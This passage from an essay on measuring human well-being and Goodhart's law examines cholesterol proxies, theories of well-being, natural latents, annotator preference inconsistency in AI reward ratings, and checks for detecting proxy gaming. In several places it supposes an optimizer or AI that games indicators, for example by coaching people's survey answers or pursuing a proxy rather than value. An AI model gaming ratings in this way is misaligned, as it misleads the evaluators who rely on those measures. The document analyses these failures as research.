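| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

If only total cholesterol matters, a doctor who brings a patient's total to medium can expect a risk of 30 percent, however she does it. If HDL protects and LDL harms, the same total gives a risk of either 10 or 80 percent, depending on the mix of the two. A randomized trial would produce a single figure, and the results would not show that it depended on which drug the researchers happened to use.

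Coherence depends on the outcome. In the cholesterol example, HDL also causes a second disease that LDL does not affect. Even if only total cholesterol matters for heart disease, it is an ambiguous cause of the second disease.

Past data can mislead in a similar way. Spirtes and Scheines suppose that 20 percent of people have high HDL and, independently, 40 percent have high LDL. If HDL protects the heart and LDL harms it, about 61 percent of people with a medium total have heart disease. VanderWeele (2020), in *Causal inference and constructed measures*, explains that if nothing else confounds the comparison, an average like this can be read as the result of an imaginary trial. The trial gives each person a medium total in a way drawn at random from the ways people with medium totals actually reached them. An optimizer instead uses whichever way is easiest, and if that way lowers HDL and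 raises LDL, the risk is 80 percent. The total is therefore a poor proxy for heart disease once somebody optimizes it, even though it consists entirely of its components.

In the running example, a life with health at 5 and friendship at 8 has a value of 6.2, and so does a life with health at 9 and friendship at 2. The two lives probably differ in how long they last and how often the person calls a doctor, so value fails the test as a cause of either outcome. This is only a weak objection to the composite reading, because a composite, like a tailored aggregate, can be a useful summary without being a cause. But the failure does make value harder to detect, because an outcome that responds differently to health and friendship is evidence of their mix rather than their total.

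### Theories of well-being and of preference

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good for the person who lives it, and their theories assign different roles to the same indicators.

| Theory | What value is | What the indicators are | Goodhart failures it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure minus pain | Health and friendship, as causes; reports of pleasure, as effects | Causal, if an optimizer acts on the reports; regressional or extremal, if it relies on a few of the causes |
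| Objective-list theory | Several goods, such as health and friendship | The goods themselves, as components | Extremal and adversarial, if the list, weights or rule are wrong; causal, if it acts on records |
| Preference theory, mentalist version | Getting what one prefers, where a preference is a mental state | Choices and ratings, as effects of preferences | Causal, if an optimizer changes choices alone; regressional, if choices contain errors |
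| Preference theory, behaviorist version | Getting what one prefers, where a preference is a pattern in choices | Choices, as components of preferences | Extremal, if the pattern doesn't extend to new situations |

On a hedonist view, health relates to value as hours without food relate to hunger. Suppose a unit of health usually adds 0.6 to a person's pleasure. If she gains that unit but develops a constant ringing in her ears that takes away 1, she has 0.4 less pleasure than before, so a hedonist concludes that her life has become worse. An objective-list theorist who counts only health and friendship has to say that the ringing matters only as a loss of health. Hedonism has an advantage for measurement if all pleasures differ only in strength and duration, because they then share a unit and nobody has to choose weights for pleasure from a meal and pleasure from a conversation. Many people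 doubt that pleasures are this uniform.

Experiments can't easily decide between hedonism and an objective-list theory, because both predict that better friendships usually improve people's lives and their moods. The theories disagree when pleasure is the same but the other goods differ. Suppose two women enjoy their lives equally, but one has friends who like her and the other has friends who are pretending. A hedonist would say their lives are equally good, while someone who counts friendship as a good in itself would say the deceived woman's life is worse, even if every measurement of their moods is identical.

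The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. Suppose an optimizer connects everyone to such a machine. If hedonism is true, this isn't a Goodhart failure, but if friendship and achievement are also components of value, the optimizer has left out most of what matters. Readers' judgments about which description is right are evidence about what the components of value are, as they were in the case of the woman whose family lies to her.

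The dispute over preferences is easier to connect with data. Suppose a woman takes whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria puts at eye level. A mentalist can say that she prefers fruit and that the placement of the cake led her astray. On that view, an optimizer that sells more cake by moving it changes an indicator without giving her more of what she prefers. A behaviorist holds that there is no further fact behind her choices, so a summary of her preferences must record that her choices depend on placement.

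The behaviorist therefore can't call the cake a mistake except by appealing to other choices she makes or would make. Composites of ratings have the same difficulty. Some patterns of choice also fit no ranking, as when she takes cake over fruit, fruit over yogurt and yogurt over cake. And her choices in cafeterias are weak evidence of what she would choose if an optimizer offered her a completely different life, so the behaviorist version leaves extremal Goodhart possible.

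### Natural latents

Some researchers in AI alignment hope that value, or at least the concepts people use to describe it, has a structure that different minds would discover independently. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state conditions under which this happens. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations. It is natural over a set of observed parts if it meets two conditions:

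- Mediation: once the latent is known, the parts are independent of one another.
- Redundancy: each part is enough by itself to determine the latent.

Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one chunk gives almost no further information about a distant chunk. The bias of a die is similar. The first 500 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate of it, and the rolls are otherwise unrelated.

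The approximation can be very good. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a single flip of a fair coin. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

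The central theorem on natural latents is that any latent that meets the mediation condition determines any latent that meets the redundancy condition. The mediator contains all the information that two parts share, and redundant information is in both parts, so the mediator must contain it too. A natural latent meets both conditions, so two natural latents over the same parts determine each other. Suppose a person and an AI system make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and those parts are independent given the AI's latent. Then the AI's latent contains everything in the person's natural latent, even if the rest of the AI's model is very different.

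A reflective quantity with many indicators comes close to being a natural latent. Suppose a questionnaire has 200 questions, each answer is the person's value plus an independent error, and value and each error have a variance of 1. Given the person's value, the answers are independent. Either half of the questionnaire is enough to estimate value with a typical error of about 0.1, compared with about 0.71 for a single question.

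But the natural latent may not be value. If people's moods affect all their answers equally, the latent is value plus mood, because that sum makes the answers independent and can be inferred from either half of the questionnaire. A person and an AI that both found this latent would understand each other perfectly, but they would be talking about something other than how good people's lives are.

A composite of unrelated goods fails both conditions. In the running example, knowing that health is 5 leaves value anywhere between 3 and 7, so health doesn't determine value. The mediation condition requires health and friendship to be independent once value is fixed, but fixing value makes them dependent. At a value of 6.2, anyone with health at 5 must have friendship at 8, and anyone with health at 9 must have friendship at 2. If the two goods are independent to begin with, a constant meets the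 mediation condition, so by the theorem the only natural latent over them is a constant.

Adding more goods can hide the problem. With 100 equally important and unrelated goods, any 99 account for 99 percent of the variance in the total, so the total looks easy to recover from most of its parts. But half of the goods account for only 50 percent, and for a fixed total, any increase in the sum of one half must be matched by an equal decrease in the other.

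The individual goods are better candidates, because blood tests, stamina and days spent in bed all carry information about health, and many separate conversations do the same for a friendship. An AI might therefore share people's concepts of health and friendship, which would help it list the components of value, but still have no natural way to find out how much weight each one has in a life.

Even if value were a natural latent, Goodhart's law could still apply. The temperature of a room is a natural latent, and people can still warm every thermometer in the room without warming the room itself. The theorem also concerns translation between models, so an AI could represent human value accurately and still aim at something else.

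### Evidence that neither model fits

VanderWeele argues that data often violate both models, using a study of social integration and heart disease as an example. The study followed 76,362 American nurses from 1992 to 2014. Each nurse's integration score added up four indicators: attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends, and marital status. The quarter of nurses with the highest scores had a 21 percent lower rate of new heart disease than the quarter with the lowest.

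When the researchers examined the four indicators separately, they found that women who attended religious services more than once a week had an 18 percent lower rate, but they estimated almost no difference for the other three indicators. If a single quantity called social integration protects the heart, all four indicators should be associated with a lower rate, whether that quantity causes them or they form it.

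VanderWeele concludes that each model is partly right. Researchers construct their measures from indicators, as in a formative model, and something in the world causes those indicators, as in a reflective model. But what causes them is usually too complicated for one number to describe. Even a single indicator, such as attendance at religious services, covers differences in content, length, style and what the congregation expects of its members.

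This evidence counts less against the view that value is a composite than against the view that social integration is a cause. The study was observational, and an estimate close to zero may hide a small effect. More importantly, a composite of value doesn't need to cause anything, including heart disease. VanderWeele's point about complexity is harder to answer. If friendship is a mixture of trust, affection and time spent together, an optimizer that raises "friendship" faces the same problem of components and weights within friendship.

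VanderWeele also observes that the choice of questions can make the same subject look reflective or formative. Five general statements about satisfaction with life resemble symptoms of one underlying state, while separate questions about work, family, health and money resemble parts of an index. A good fit to either model may therefore depend more on how the researchers wrote the questionnaire than on how people's lives are structured.

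Brauer and colleagues call a third possibility measurement fiction, in which the name of a quantity is only a label for things that tend to occur together. They point out that reflective, formative and fictional quantities can all pass the usual checks, including good statistical fit and successful prediction. "A good life" may be a label of this kind. Health, friendship and money often go together, so "she is doing well" is a convenient way to describe someone without specifying which of them she has.

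If "human value" is only a label for its components, with no correct total, an optimizer can't miss the total, but it can still make the label useless. Once a program has sent thousands of people to remote clinics that improve their health and end their friendships, "doing well" no longer describes any of them accurately. People's considered judgments count against the view that the total is purely fictional. Those who refuse to trade two close friends for slightly better health are at least treating friendship and health as comparable. If such judgments support only a range of weights for the components, value may be a composite for some comparisons and little more than a label for others.

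The reflective reading of preferences has a related weakness, because there may be no preference behind an answer. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews six decades of research on this problem and applies it to the ratings developers use to train language models. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question varied almost randomly over time. Psychologists have also found that people construct preferences when asked for them. People respond differently to a 90 percent survival rate and a 10 percent mortality rate, and they may choose one option over another but rate the rejected option higher.

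The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish a weak preference from a missing one. Suppose annotators, the people who compare answers for developers, choose answer A over answer B 75 percent of the time. The model assigns A a reward 1.1 higher than B's, whether every annotator leans towards A and picks it three times out of four, or half firmly prefer A and the other half have no preference and guess.

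Asking every annotator again would help to tell these cases apart. Assuming that each annotator's two answers are otherwise independent, about 62.5 percent would repeat their choice if all leaned towards A, compared with 75 percent if half were firm and half were guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checks of this kind. In their account, a genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded, to predict what the person does, and to fit with their related attitudes.

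Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much inconsistent answers matter in two existing collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases, and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These large changes don't show that the remaining verdicts are more accurate, because inconsistent annotators may also differ from the others in their values. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency can't show whether people understand the question the same way. For example, one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

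These findings count most heavily against mentalists who assume that every choice reflects an underlying preference, and less against those who claim this only about familiar matters. For example, a woman may have a firm and lasting preference for living near her sister but no preference between two polite greetings from a chatbot.

### Components above and effects below

A mixed model, in which components or causes determine value and value in turn has effects, probably describes human value better than either pure model. Hedonism fits this model, since friendship causes pleasure and pleasure causes smiles and good ratings. An objective-list theorist can accept a similar model, in which health and friendship make up the value of a life, and people's awareness of how their lives are going affects what they say and choose. Constructed preferences also fit, since whatever considerations come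 to mind form the preference, and the preference produces the answer.

Because the two kinds of indicator in a mixed model lie on different sides of value, an evaluator can check one against the other.

Suppose again that a unit of health adds 0.6 to value, and that value has a loading of 1 on a satisfaction rating and 0.5 on a mood rating. The evaluator knows these numbers. If a program raises a woman's health by one unit and doesn't change her friendships, the evaluator expects her satisfaction rating to rise by 0.6 and her mood rating by 0.3.

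| What happened besides the gain in health | Change in satisfaction rating | Change in mood rating | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| She began seeing more of her children, which wasn't on the list | +3 | +1.5 | +3 |
| The program coached her on the satisfaction question | +3 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| The program coached her on both questions, in proportion to the loadings | +3 | +1.5 | +0.6 |

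When satisfaction rises by 3, the gain in health explains only 0.6 of that rise. The mood rating helps explain the rest. If mood rises in proportion, something probably raised value itself, and the evaluator should look for a component missing from the list. If mood rises by only 0.3, coaching is more likely.

The check can also raise a false alarm. If time with her children affects her mood more than her satisfaction, the ratings won't rise in proportion even though her life has improved. The check also misses a program that coaches her on both questions in the right proportion, because it produces the same ratings as one that gives her more time with her children. To tell the two programs apart, the evaluator has to find out whether she is seeing more of her children.
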